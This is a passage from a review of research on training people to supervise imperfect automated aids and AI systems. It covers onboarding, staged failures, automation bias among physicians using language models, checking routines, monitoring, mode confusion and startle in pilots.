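Only the two groups with information about the individual case did significantly better than people working alone. The overall figure of 80% made people more likely to follow the model but did not significantly improve their answers.

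Case-specific figures helped people decide when to trust the model, but could also mislead them. Behzad and colleagues selected the model's eight errors so that the figures gave a warning for four and false reassurance for the other four. People who saw either kind of figure were less likely to follow the errors that came with a warning, and more likely to follow the others, than people who saw only the prediction. They did not rate their understanding of the model higher than the other groups did, so people can apparently rely on a system more appropriately without feeling that they know how it works.

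The participants saw these figures while making each decision. Training could teach similar facts in advance, but the operator would then have to recognise which kind of case had come up.

### Telling operators about false alarms

Detection systems make two kinds of error, false alarms and misses, and designers can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. The balance between them is the system's response bias. Designers of mine detectors accept many false alarms because a missed mine may sink a ship.

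Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people from a university to look for mines in sonar images. A simulated recognition aid drew a box around suspicious objects. The researchers controlled its errors, so the study did not test how a learned detector fails. The aid gave a false alarm in 12% of the images without a mine at one setting and 24% at the other. It missed fewer mines at the higher setting, so it was right about 83% of all images at both settings. The researchers told half of the participants the false-alarm rate before each block of images.

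Participants who did not know the aid's false-alarm rate became more willing to report a mine when it raised more alarms, although mines were no more common. Those who knew the rate kept nearly the same standard at both settings and trusted the aid more, but they were not significantly better at telling mines from harmless objects. Overall, participants classified 81% or 82% of the images correctly with the aid, compared with 84% without it after some practice. Knowing the false-alarm rate can stop people from copying a system's bias, but they cannot tell from it which alarms are false. Knocton and colleagues caution that trained sonar operators might recognise errors that these novices missed.

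The rate also omits the chance that a box contains a mine, which the operator needs to know when one appears. At the higher setting, the aid marked 45 of every 50 images with a mine and 12 of every 50 without one, so 45 of its 57 alarms, or 79%, were correct. That figure depended on half of the images containing a mine. If only ten images in 1,000 did, the aid would mark nine of them and raise about 238 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct. An operator trained on the first set of images would have learned to trust the alarms far too much. Knocton and colleagues suggest that the probability that an alarm is correct, known as the positive predictive value, may guide operators better than error rates do.

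### Onboarding by selected examples

Instead of reading that an aid is weak in certain conditions, trainees can learn to recognise those conditions from examples. This method goes back to *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), in which participants worked through selected cases and wrote down a lesson from each. About half of them correctly identified where the AI tended to fail, and their performance improved. Since the other half did not find the pattern, the next version supplied the rule. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the preparation of the lessons. Their method has five steps:

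1. Record how people perform without the AI, and when they rely on it before any training.
2. Search for regions, meaning groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little.
3. Describe each region in words and attach a rule, either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it.
4. Give the trainee an example from the region, together with the AI's answer. After the trainee responds, show whether each of them was right, then present the rule, the accuracy of people and AI in that region, and more examples.
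5. Repeat the lessons in which the trainee answered wrongly.

The search in step 2 looks for regions where a rule would prevent many errors. When every error counts equally, the calculation is simple:

*gain = errors with present habits − errors when following the rule*

In the grid example, an operator who always follows the assistant makes 40 errors in storms and would make 20 without it, so a rule to ignore it in storms would prevent 20 errors. A rule to follow it in ordinary weather would prevent none, because this operator already does so. For an operator who distrusts the assistant and never uses it, the ordinary-weather rule is the important one, because it would prevent 135 errors.

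The description in step 3 has to separate the region from everything outside it. A language model drafts the description, and the program then looks for cases that do not fit. For one group of road images, the first draft mentioned a highway at night in various kinds of weather. The program then found a similar image outside the group, showing a busy city street. After further revision, the description specified a clear, uncongested highway.

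Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with learned AI systems. In one, groups of about 50 people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images, and each person judged 20 images. People alone were right 78.5% of the time and the AI 79.0%. People who used the AI without the lessons were right 77.2% of the time, and those who had taken the lessons 82.6%, a statistically significant improvement. A simpler version of the lessons, with regions from another method and no written rules, led to 80.4% accuracy, which was not significantly better than no lessons. Teaching people the rules beforehand and also showing them the rules' recommendations during the task gave no further benefit.

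All participants, including those without lessons, had first seen a card with basic facts about the AI. It gave the AI's accuracy as 78% on average, 90% for images with more than five traffic lights, and 62% for images with one to four. Since everyone had seen the card, the improvement came from practising with examples and rules.

In the other task, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early language model. Onboarding made no difference, with 74.4% of answers correct after the lessons and 75.0% without them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The model was much more accurate than the participants, who scored only 52.8% alone, so they had less to gain from knowing when to ignore it. Its written explanations also often expressed uncertainty, which already warned people to be careful.

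Later studies still leave doubt about whether onboarding works for language models. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) investigated why it had failed. The paper measured whether people could anticipate the model's errors, rather than how well person and model performed together. Teaching improved people's predictions in 10 subjects and made them worse in four. This may be because some descriptions of error patterns are harder than others to apply to a new question. For example, people can see whether a rule about blurred images applies, but they have to classify a question before they can apply a rule about a type of reasoning.

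Results outside language models are mixed too. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) varied the onboarding and the disclosure of limitations for members of the public who used an AI system to assess possible skin cancer. Neither examples nor information given in advance ensured that people judged the system's trustworthiness adequately, and experience with the system did not always help. Lay users may lack the medical knowledge to apply what they are taught, so the result does not show how well such teaching would work with dermatologists.

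People who know their field can discover some of an AI system's weaknesses themselves. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced quiz players who competed alongside AI teammates built on language models. The players knew nothing about these teammates at first, but could watch their answers and silence them for the rest of a game. Players silenced the AI teammates up to 30% more often on topics where the AI was weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams scored better than they would have by leaving their AI teammates active. But 73% of the decisions to silence one came later than would have been best with perfect foresight. No team could have matched that standard, but the delay shows that people who learn a system's weaknesses on the job may rely on it for too long. This loses a few points in a quiz, but could cause serious harm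 in safety-critical work.

Some errors are also easier for people to learn than others. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with 25 participants. People formed better mental models when the task involved fewer features, the errors were less random and the boundary between decisions was simpler. A developer choosing between two equally accurate models could therefore make training easier by picking the one whose failures follow a pattern operators can recognise.

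### What nobody can teach

A course can cover only weaknesses that someone has found and described. In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study, AI experts observed that developers often write the sections on limits of use too vaguely. Developers without a clinical background struggle to judge which limitations matter to a patient. The experts recommended writing these sections with people from other disciplines, and noted that practice sessions can reveal misuses the developers had not anticipated.

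Developers cannot answer some questions, such as why a learned system produced a particular output, so better documents will not help with these. An instructor who offers a plausible but unsupported explanation may give trainees false confidence in their predictions. Testing can show where errors are common, though only roughly and without explaining them. Much of the useful teaching described above relies on this kind of knowledge.

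The income study shows how coarse a description of an AI system's weak regions can be. Behzad and colleagues trained a second model, a decision tree, on their first model's past errors to estimate where it would fail. The tree was right 66% of the time on data balanced so that guessing would be right half of the time. It had 517 nodes, far too many to memorise, and still missed much of the pattern. Mozannar and colleagues tested how well their program could find strong and weak regions that they had set in simulated AI systems and people. The regions it found scored between 0.02 and 0.17, on a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Such regions can still reduce errors, as the traffic-light experiment showed, but a trainee should not conclude that the system is safe everywhere outside them.

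Testing cannot reveal the errors a system will make in conditions the tests did not include, and even what is known about its errors may be wrong after an update. Trainers can teach operators to recognise signs that conditions have changed, such as a sensor reading outside its usual range. Some of the AI experts interviewed about clinical systems thought it safest to build limits into the software, for example by blocking predictions for cases outside its intended scope. This works only for weaknesses that somebody has already identified. For the others, operators need evidence that does not come from the system, and enough skill to do the work without the system.

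## Practising with AI errors

In failure exposure, trainees encounter real or staged errors during training, when missing one does no harm. This gives them more than a warning that the system makes mistakes, which does not ensure that they will look for them. The most detailed experiments on failure exposure, from the Berlin Institute of Technology, used classic automation, a diagnostic aid whose errors the experimenters scripted. Trials with language models are newer, and most test how people cope with errors after a course or lecture, not whether practice with errors helps.

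### Two missed faults

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning with direct experience of errors. The study analysed the behaviour of 23 engineering students supervising a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system keeps the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within limits until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and lists what to do.

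Operators can check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the past four minutes. Each reading appears only after a mouse click and vanishes after ten seconds, which let the experimenters count how often people checked. Participants also had to record a value every minute and click on a symbol that appeared at unpredictable times, so checking competed with these tasks.

The experiment had four stages:

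1. In a four-hour session on the first day, everyone learned to find and manage faults without the aid.
2. On the second day, everyone practised with the aid for an hour, on ten faults. The experimenters told them all that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it.
3. For half of the participants, the aid worked perfectly during this practice. For the other half, it missed two of the ten faults. These participants wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20 minutes how well they had done.
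4. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warning only | Warning and two missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Did not notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
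| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Participants who had met missed faults in training looked at the readings more often while the aid was silent, and far fewer of them overlooked the first fault that it failed to announce. By the second missed fault, the difference had nearly gone, probably because the warned group had learned the same lesson from the first. Researchers call this a first-failure effect, meaning that people cope worst with the first error of a system that has always worked. Operators can therefore learn at work what they did not learn in training, but only by going through a real failure.

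The groups were very small. In the exposed group, 18% was two people out of 11. The warned group's percentages fit eight out of ten and two out of nine, so they seem to leave out a few of its members. The difference at the first missed fault was still statistically significant. But participants were tested on the same day they practised, so the experiment cannot show how long the effect lasts.

### Each kind of error needs its own practice

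Exposure to missed faults did not make participants more careful about the aid's diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and the 74% of participants who followed the wrong diagnosis came almost equally from each group. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, participants who met false diagnoses in training later verified diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning. However, they did not look at the readings more often while the aid was silent.

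People apparently judge an aid's alarm and its diagnoses separately. This is sensible, since an aid that misses some faults may still be good at diagnosing those it finds. A lesson about one function will therefore probably not carry over to another.

In a later experiment, forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process with automation that was fully reliable, tended to miss faults, or found faults but tended to misdiagnose them. A week later, they worked for three hours and encountered one missed fault and one wrong diagnosis. Automation bias was very high when people who had trained with missed faults received a wrong diagnosis. Perhaps they had learned that the system could miss faults but that they could trust it when it reported one.

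Wrong diagnoses also led to many more operator errors than missed faults did. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, found the same pattern in another process simulation. They let participants get used to an aid that worked perfectly, then either removed its advice or made it wrong. Both changes reduced accuracy, but wrong advice reduced it much more than missing advice, which at least alerts operators that they have to diagnose the fault themselves.

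Suppose the grid operator's assistant warns of overloads, names their cause and recommends a switching action. An operator who has practised finding overloads that the assistant did not announce has not practised questioning a wrong cause or rejecting an action that would overload a neighbouring line, so a course needs a separate exercise for each kind of error. It is less clear whether people separate a language model's functions in the same way, because the model may give the warning, cause and recommendation in one fluent answer.

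### How one wrong diagnosis affects the next

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 engineering students a similar life-support simulation. The students first learned to diagnose seven faults by hand, and only those who passed a test could take part. The experimenters then introduced the aid, explained that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and told everyone to check each diagnosis before confirming it.

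Half of the participants saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Everyone then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The experimenters had told participants that the session would be longer than it was, so nobody could expect an error at the end.

| Followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
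| No earlier error | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier error | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single earlier error reduced commission errors from 20% to 5%. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference, but with only 11 errors in total, the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

Among people who saw 20 correct diagnoses, trust fell sharply after an early error and took about that many correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. They looked at 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92.0% among people who had not seen an early error, and the difference lasted the whole two hours. Instructors therefore cannot find out whether operators are still checking a system by asking how much they trust it. A habit that lasts two hours may still fade over months without an error.

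In this experiment, participants who had been warned but had not yet experienced a wrong diagnosis followed the aid's wrong diagnosis in 20% of cases, compared with 74% in the experiment with missed faults. They also checked more of the necessary readings. One possible explanation is that they had to prove they could diagnose faults by hand before they received the aid, which would support Bainbridge's view that supervisors need manual skill. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the two simulations differed in other ways, such as whether the aid carried out the repair itself.

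### Looking without seeing

Some people follow wrong advice after looking at everything they need to disprove it. In the experiment with missed faults, about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had done this. To find out why, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the program as soon as participants had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked them which readings they had checked and what these had shown.

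Of the eleven people who had accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, but it was much too low, which pointed to a different fault. The eleventh person knew that the readings contradicted the aid, followed it anyway and could not clearly explain why. By contrast, only four of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis could not recall all the readings they had checked.

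Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) give a longer account of this research in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* and treat these as three forms of automation bias. People may check too little, look at the evidence without attending to it, or see the contradiction and discount it. The evidence for the second form is limited because it comes from only four people. They also answered after accepting the diagnosis, so some may have noticed the low flow and then remembered it as normal because that fitted their decision.

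Professionals can also follow an automated aid despite evidence that it is wrong. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. An aid improved their decisions when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than pilots without one, mainly because they followed it even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that it was wrong. The effect was stronger with an aid that recommended what to do than with one that only showed where the ice was.

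*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues of how far expertise protects people from errors when they believe an AI system is advising them. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product, though the experimenters had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the very experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A 30% error rate is far above what a hospital would accept, so the effect may not be as large in practice. The result still makes it unsafe to assume that experts will catch AI errors without specific training.

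### A routine for checking

If people can look at a reading without taking it in, an instruction to "always check the system" is too vague. Instructors can teach a fixed routine instead. For the grid operator, whose assistant recommends opening a switch to relieve an overloaded line, it might run as follows:

1. **Form a view.** Before reading the recommendation, look at the line currents and decide what is probably wrong and what might relieve it.
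2. **Seek disconfirming data.** Ask which reading would show that the recommendation is wrong, such as the current on the neighbouring line, and get it from a source that the assistant does not control.
3. **Compare.** Say what the reading should be if the assistant is right, then say what it is.
4. **Decide.** Follow the recommendation, reject it, or take a safe temporary measure while someone resolves the contradiction.

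None of these experiments tested the whole routine, but there is evidence for parts of it. Studies of clinicians and language models support the first step. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI system's advice when they saw it before making up their own minds. A language model's explanations had a particularly strong effect on physicians when shown first. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians rarely gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one, but were more susceptible when its output came early and with little help in interpreting it.

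The second step is harder than it sounds, because people who check often look for support. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's answer, which cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether each source supported the model's answer. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when they thought at least one source supported it, and 92% of the time otherwise. The researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so answers with such sources may have been more convincing in other ways. Even so, reading the system's own citations is not an independent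 check.

Operators can learn in advance which data would disprove a recommendation. In the Berlin simulation, most faults had distinct symptoms, and two to four readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, so knowing which readings mattered kept the check short. Bahner and colleagues found that participants who rejected the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it.

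The third step is meant for people who look at a reading without taking it in, since they cannot then state its value. The fourth is meant for those who notice a contradiction but discount it. If operators agree beforehand, for example, that nobody carries out a switching action while a relevant reading contradicts it, they do not have to weigh the system's reputation against the evidence under pressure. Both steps are inferred from how people fail, and trainers should test them before relying on them.

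The routine also takes time. Patriot crews facing ballistic missiles, for example, may not have enough time to form an independent view and search for contrary evidence. When decisions are that fast, operators can only practise recognising a few known signs of error.

### Learning who was right

Trainees learn little from staged errors if they never find out that the system was wrong. Outcome feedback shows them the correct answer after each case, so they can compare their own judgement with the system's. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, investigated whether such feedback helps people work with AI.

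Berger and colleagues reanalysed 74 studies that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had pooled in 2024. The original analysis found that people with AI advice performed worse, on average, than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Berger and colleagues suspected that participants had little chance to learn. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice cases or outcome feedback. Only ten studies included any condition with feedback.

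The table gives their estimates of synergy, which is how much better the combination did than whichever of the two was better alone. A value of 0.3 means it was better by about 0.3 standard deviations, and a negative value means it was worse. The ranges are 95% credible intervals.

| | Without feedback | With feedback | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
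| Conditions with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

The statistical model estimates the differences separately, so they do not exactly match the gaps between the other columns. The clearest result is that people who received explanations without feedback did worse with the AI than the better of the person or the AI alone. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and without feedback people can't learn which explanations to believe. When people received both, the estimate was positive, but it was based on only 24 results and its interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback made a difference when people received no explanations.

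These results are correlational. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others on the same task, so the studies with feedback may have had easier tasks or more predictable AI systems. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. This makes some alternative explanations less likely but does not rule out differences that nobody recorded. A team could also improve its average synergy without getting better at catching rare, dangerous errors.

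Real work often provides poor feedback. A doctor may learn weeks later, or never, whether a diagnosis was right, and a grid operator who rejects a switching plan will not see what it would have done. A simulator can show either outcome immediately.

People also need feedback because they cannot easily tell when an AI system has misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, followed by a practice case with a chatbot. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using it. Sixty-five became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the AI as more influential than the rest did, so students could tell that it had changed their minds but not whether it had helped. Hayden and colleagues recommend that teachers discuss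 such cases with students afterwards.

### Can training reduce automation bias?

The best-known review of the subject, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), seems to rule training out. It concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. However, it covered research on classic automation, and two of the Berlin experiments, which Manzey co-authored, had already shown that exposure to failures changes behaviour.

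Much of the contradiction disappears if "prevented" means "eliminated", because no training method in these studies eliminated the errors. Two of 11 exposed participants still overlooked each missed fault, and two of 44 still followed a second wrong diagnosis. Several methods did reduce the errors, though, and a safety manager would care about a fall from 20% to 5%.

Training reduced only some kinds of error, and these differed between studies. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, for people working alone and in pairs. In later work, exposure to missed faults reduced omission errors but not commission errors. Unlike the 2000 training, Chan's short video on complacency made seafarers more likely to notice a fault that their autopilot did not announce. The courses differed in content, and the tasks differed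 in how easy the fault was to see, so these results do not support a general rule about what instruction alone can do.

For learned AI systems, some of the best evidence that training can help comes from a traffic-light experiment by Mozannar and colleagues. Practice with examples and feedback made people more accurate, but the same method failed with a language model.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that most seems to support the pessimists. All 44 physicians in the trial, which was run in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024.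 For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Physicians given some faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given only sound ones scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This figure averages over all cases, including three in which both groups received sound advice. If those three contributed nothing to the difference, physicians lost an average of about 28 points per case with a planted error.

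Wrong advice still misled some physicians in the trial after 20 hours of AI literacy training. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because both groups had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 28 points too, or 40. The comparison is also demanding, because the physicians without faulty advice received correct answers that the others did not. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign only some physicians to the course, then give both groups the same faulty recommendations.

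*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested a change to the display. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which were deliberately wrong in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score and a coloured traffic light based on the average rating of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues, but Behzad and colleagues had found that information about the individual case helped where an overall accuracy figure did not. Even after general training, these physicians evidently made errors that a specific warning could prevent.

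Together, these studies support a more limited claim than the one in the 2010 review. Practice with a system's errors can reduce the kinds of error that people have practised, at least for a while and in a simulator. Warnings and general courses have a weaker record and should not be the only safeguard.

### When errors teach distrust

Staged errors can also make people reject good advice. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

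Some loss of confidence is reasonable, because a tool that fails half the time is worth less. If participants expected the success rate they had just seen, using the tool was worth $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five. Their bids fell less steeply than this value but started well below it. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so.

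Professionals can also do harm by distrusting AI too much. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that about three-quarters of studies on the topic found a tendency to override algorithms even after people learned that the algorithms were more accurate, and that the tendency was strongest among highly trained experts. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians completed a trial in which access to a language model raised diagnostic scores by 27.5 percentage points after adjustment. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. These physicians may have rejected sound advice or not consulted the model enough.

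The Berlin experiments are reassuring because participants who had met an early error checked more of the readings without taking significantly longer to accept or reject a diagnosis. In the experiment with a week's delay, differences in trust between the training groups also disappeared during the test. Neither result shows what happens after a course with many errors, or in work where each check takes a lot of time or effort.

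The main danger is that trainees will mistake the error rate in training for the real one. Suppose the grid assistant gives one wrong recommendation in 200. If a training day includes ten recommendations and two are wrong, the error rate is 40 times as high. Instructors cannot avoid this distortion, because trainees need to see enough errors to learn what they look like. But they can state the real rate and explain that the exercises deliberately include more errors. They should also include sound recommendations that look strange, and their feedback should count rejecting one as a mistake.

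## Staying aware and taking over control

An operator who has practised with a system's errors still has to be watching when one occurs. In 1972, all three crew members in the cockpit of an Eastern Air Lines jet over Florida were occupied with a broken light bulb. They did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding altitude, and the aircraft slowly descended into the ground. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) uses the accident to illustrate what happens when operators lose track of an automated system. Such operators may fail to detect a problem, or take too long to decide whether and how to intervene.

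Most experiments on these skills used classic automation, including simulated cars whose behaviour the experimenters had programmed. Their numerical results may not apply to learned systems, but the limits they found in human attention probably do.

### Monitoring as an active routine

People can watch a display without taking anything in. The psychologist Ulric Neisser's perceptual cycle helps to explain why. In this model, people's expectations direct where they look, and what they see there changes what they expect next. An operator who expects nothing in particular therefore has no reason to look at one part of the display rather than another. *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, by Lynch, Banks and colleagues, uses the model to study how people will supervise uncrewed ships from the shore.

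Instructors can therefore teach monitoring as a cycle of predictions. For a ship's officer supervising an autopilot, it might run as follows:

1. Know the current mode and goal. The autopilot is following the planned route and holding a heading of 090 degrees.
2. Predict the next action. In six minutes it should turn the ship to 120 degrees.
3. Compare. After six minutes, check the turn against something the autopilot does not depend on, such as the magnetic compass or the view outside.
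4. Investigate any mismatch. Find out why the ship and the prediction differ, and keep the ship safe in the meantime.

Such a comparison would have exposed the drifting gyrocompass in Chan's experiments. Airlines already expect pilots to make similar checks, according to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014). When the flight management computer, which navigates along a route the pilots have entered, calculates a new point for starting the descent, the crew should check it with a rough calculation of their own.

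Casner and colleagues also tested what pilots do about a mismatch. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots faced three instrument failures in a simulator. The researchers had secretly switched off the usual warnings for these failures.

| Pilots who... (of 16) | Altimeter lagged | Heading indicator was wrong | All airspeed readings were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
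| Cross-checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left their assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each problem, but many did not look for its cause or prevent its consequences. All five who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked, so checking alone gave little protection. The copilot was told not to point out problems, so a real crew might have done better.

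### Why attention drifts

Bainbridge noted that attention soon fades when people watch a quiet display, and reliable automation adds complacency. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by Parasuraman and others in which non-pilots worked on a simplified flight task. Participants detected more than 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines by hand. When automation took over the monitoring while they steered and managed the fuel, they detected far fewer of the automation's failures. People who only supervised the automation did not show the same decline. The participants with other work had apparently shifted their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it.

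Operators can also stop thinking about the work altogether. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked their pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20.0% of the time, although automation is supposed to free them to think ahead. The figure was 11.7% when they steered by hand using cues from a computer, and 6.9% when they steered by hand from the basic instruments alone.

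Fatigue affects some kinds of attention more than others. Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022), in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, cite an experiment in which 35 minutes of continuous work weakened people's deliberate control of attention but not their response to things that stood out. A tired operator may therefore still react to an alarm but neglect the checks that would reveal a fault that triggers no alarm. They also describe a study of professional train drivers on simulated eight-hour shifts, in which moderately tired drivers braked more than necessary, while extremely tired drivers mostly failed to act when they should have.

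Practice cannot remove these limits, but it can change what operators look for and when they look. Hinss and colleagues report that tired people switch between tasks more easily when something prompts them or they have time to prepare. This suggests linking checks to events, such as a change of mode, a waypoint or a colleague's return from a break, rather than relying on operators to remember them. Trainees also need some long, uneventful sessions, because if a fault always appears within ten minutes, they practise responding to faults but not staying alert for them.

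### Keeping track of the mode

Many systems follow different rules in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when the operator is wrong about which mode the system is in, or does not know what the current mode allows the system to do. The Patriot director's order to ready the launchers is one example.

Confusion can begin with the operator's own input. According to Gouraud and colleagues, the pilots of an airliner that crashed near Mont Sainte-Odile in France in 1992 had selected the wrong units for the descent, and the aircraft descended far more steeply than they intended. The unit appeared only on the selection button, not on the display.

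A system can also change mode by itself when it reaches a limit. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) studied cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. In a sharp bend, such a car may hand steering back to the driver but keep controlling the speed. A driver who thinks all or none of the automation has stopped will respond to the wrong situation.

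Mode awareness requires knowing which modes exist and keeping track of the one in use. Monsaingeon and colleagues had 40 drivers use a simulator over three weeks, with either a basic visual display or one that added sounds, steering-wheel feedback and an indication of how close the automation was to its limits. Drivers with the richer display understood the limits better, but this did not necessarily improve their driving when the automation stopped. The experiment compared displays, not training courses, but it gives instructors a reason to test whether trainees can act on a mode change as well as explain it.

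A course could begin with a simple map of the modes, the events that trigger changes between them and the functions that remain active in each. Rushby's method for finding automation surprises can identify the transitions that need practice. In the simulator, trainees can announce each mode change and what the system will do next. Instructors can then stage changes that are easy to miss, including some in which only one function stops.

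A learned system's behaviour can change while the display still shows the same mode, which this training does not cover. Its operators therefore have to keep comparing its behaviour with their predictions, even when the mode label is correct.

### Startle and surprise

Discovering a problem can itself impair an operator's response to it. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is a physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what people perceive and what they expected. A silent instrument fault can surprise a pilot without startling them.

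Startle causes a burst of stress. According to EASA, the European aviation regulator, pilots may then abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. Surprise creates a different problem because people interpret events through a frame, a set of related knowledge and procedures that suits the situation they think they are in. When the frame no longer fits, they have to make the effort to find another before they can choose the right procedure.

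In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams found that when an abnormal event surprised airline pilots, they took longer to respond and had considerable trouble applying procedures they had learned. Landman and colleagues noted that this experiment did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised, and included such a check in their own. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from stalls, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once with a warning beforehand and once without. Half faced the unexpected stall first.

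To make the stall unexpected, the researchers told pilots that a new part of the experiment, about disorientation, had begun. Just as the stall started, they asked the pilots to rate how sick they felt on a scale beside the throttle. On average, pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10, compared with 1.4 when they expected the stall.

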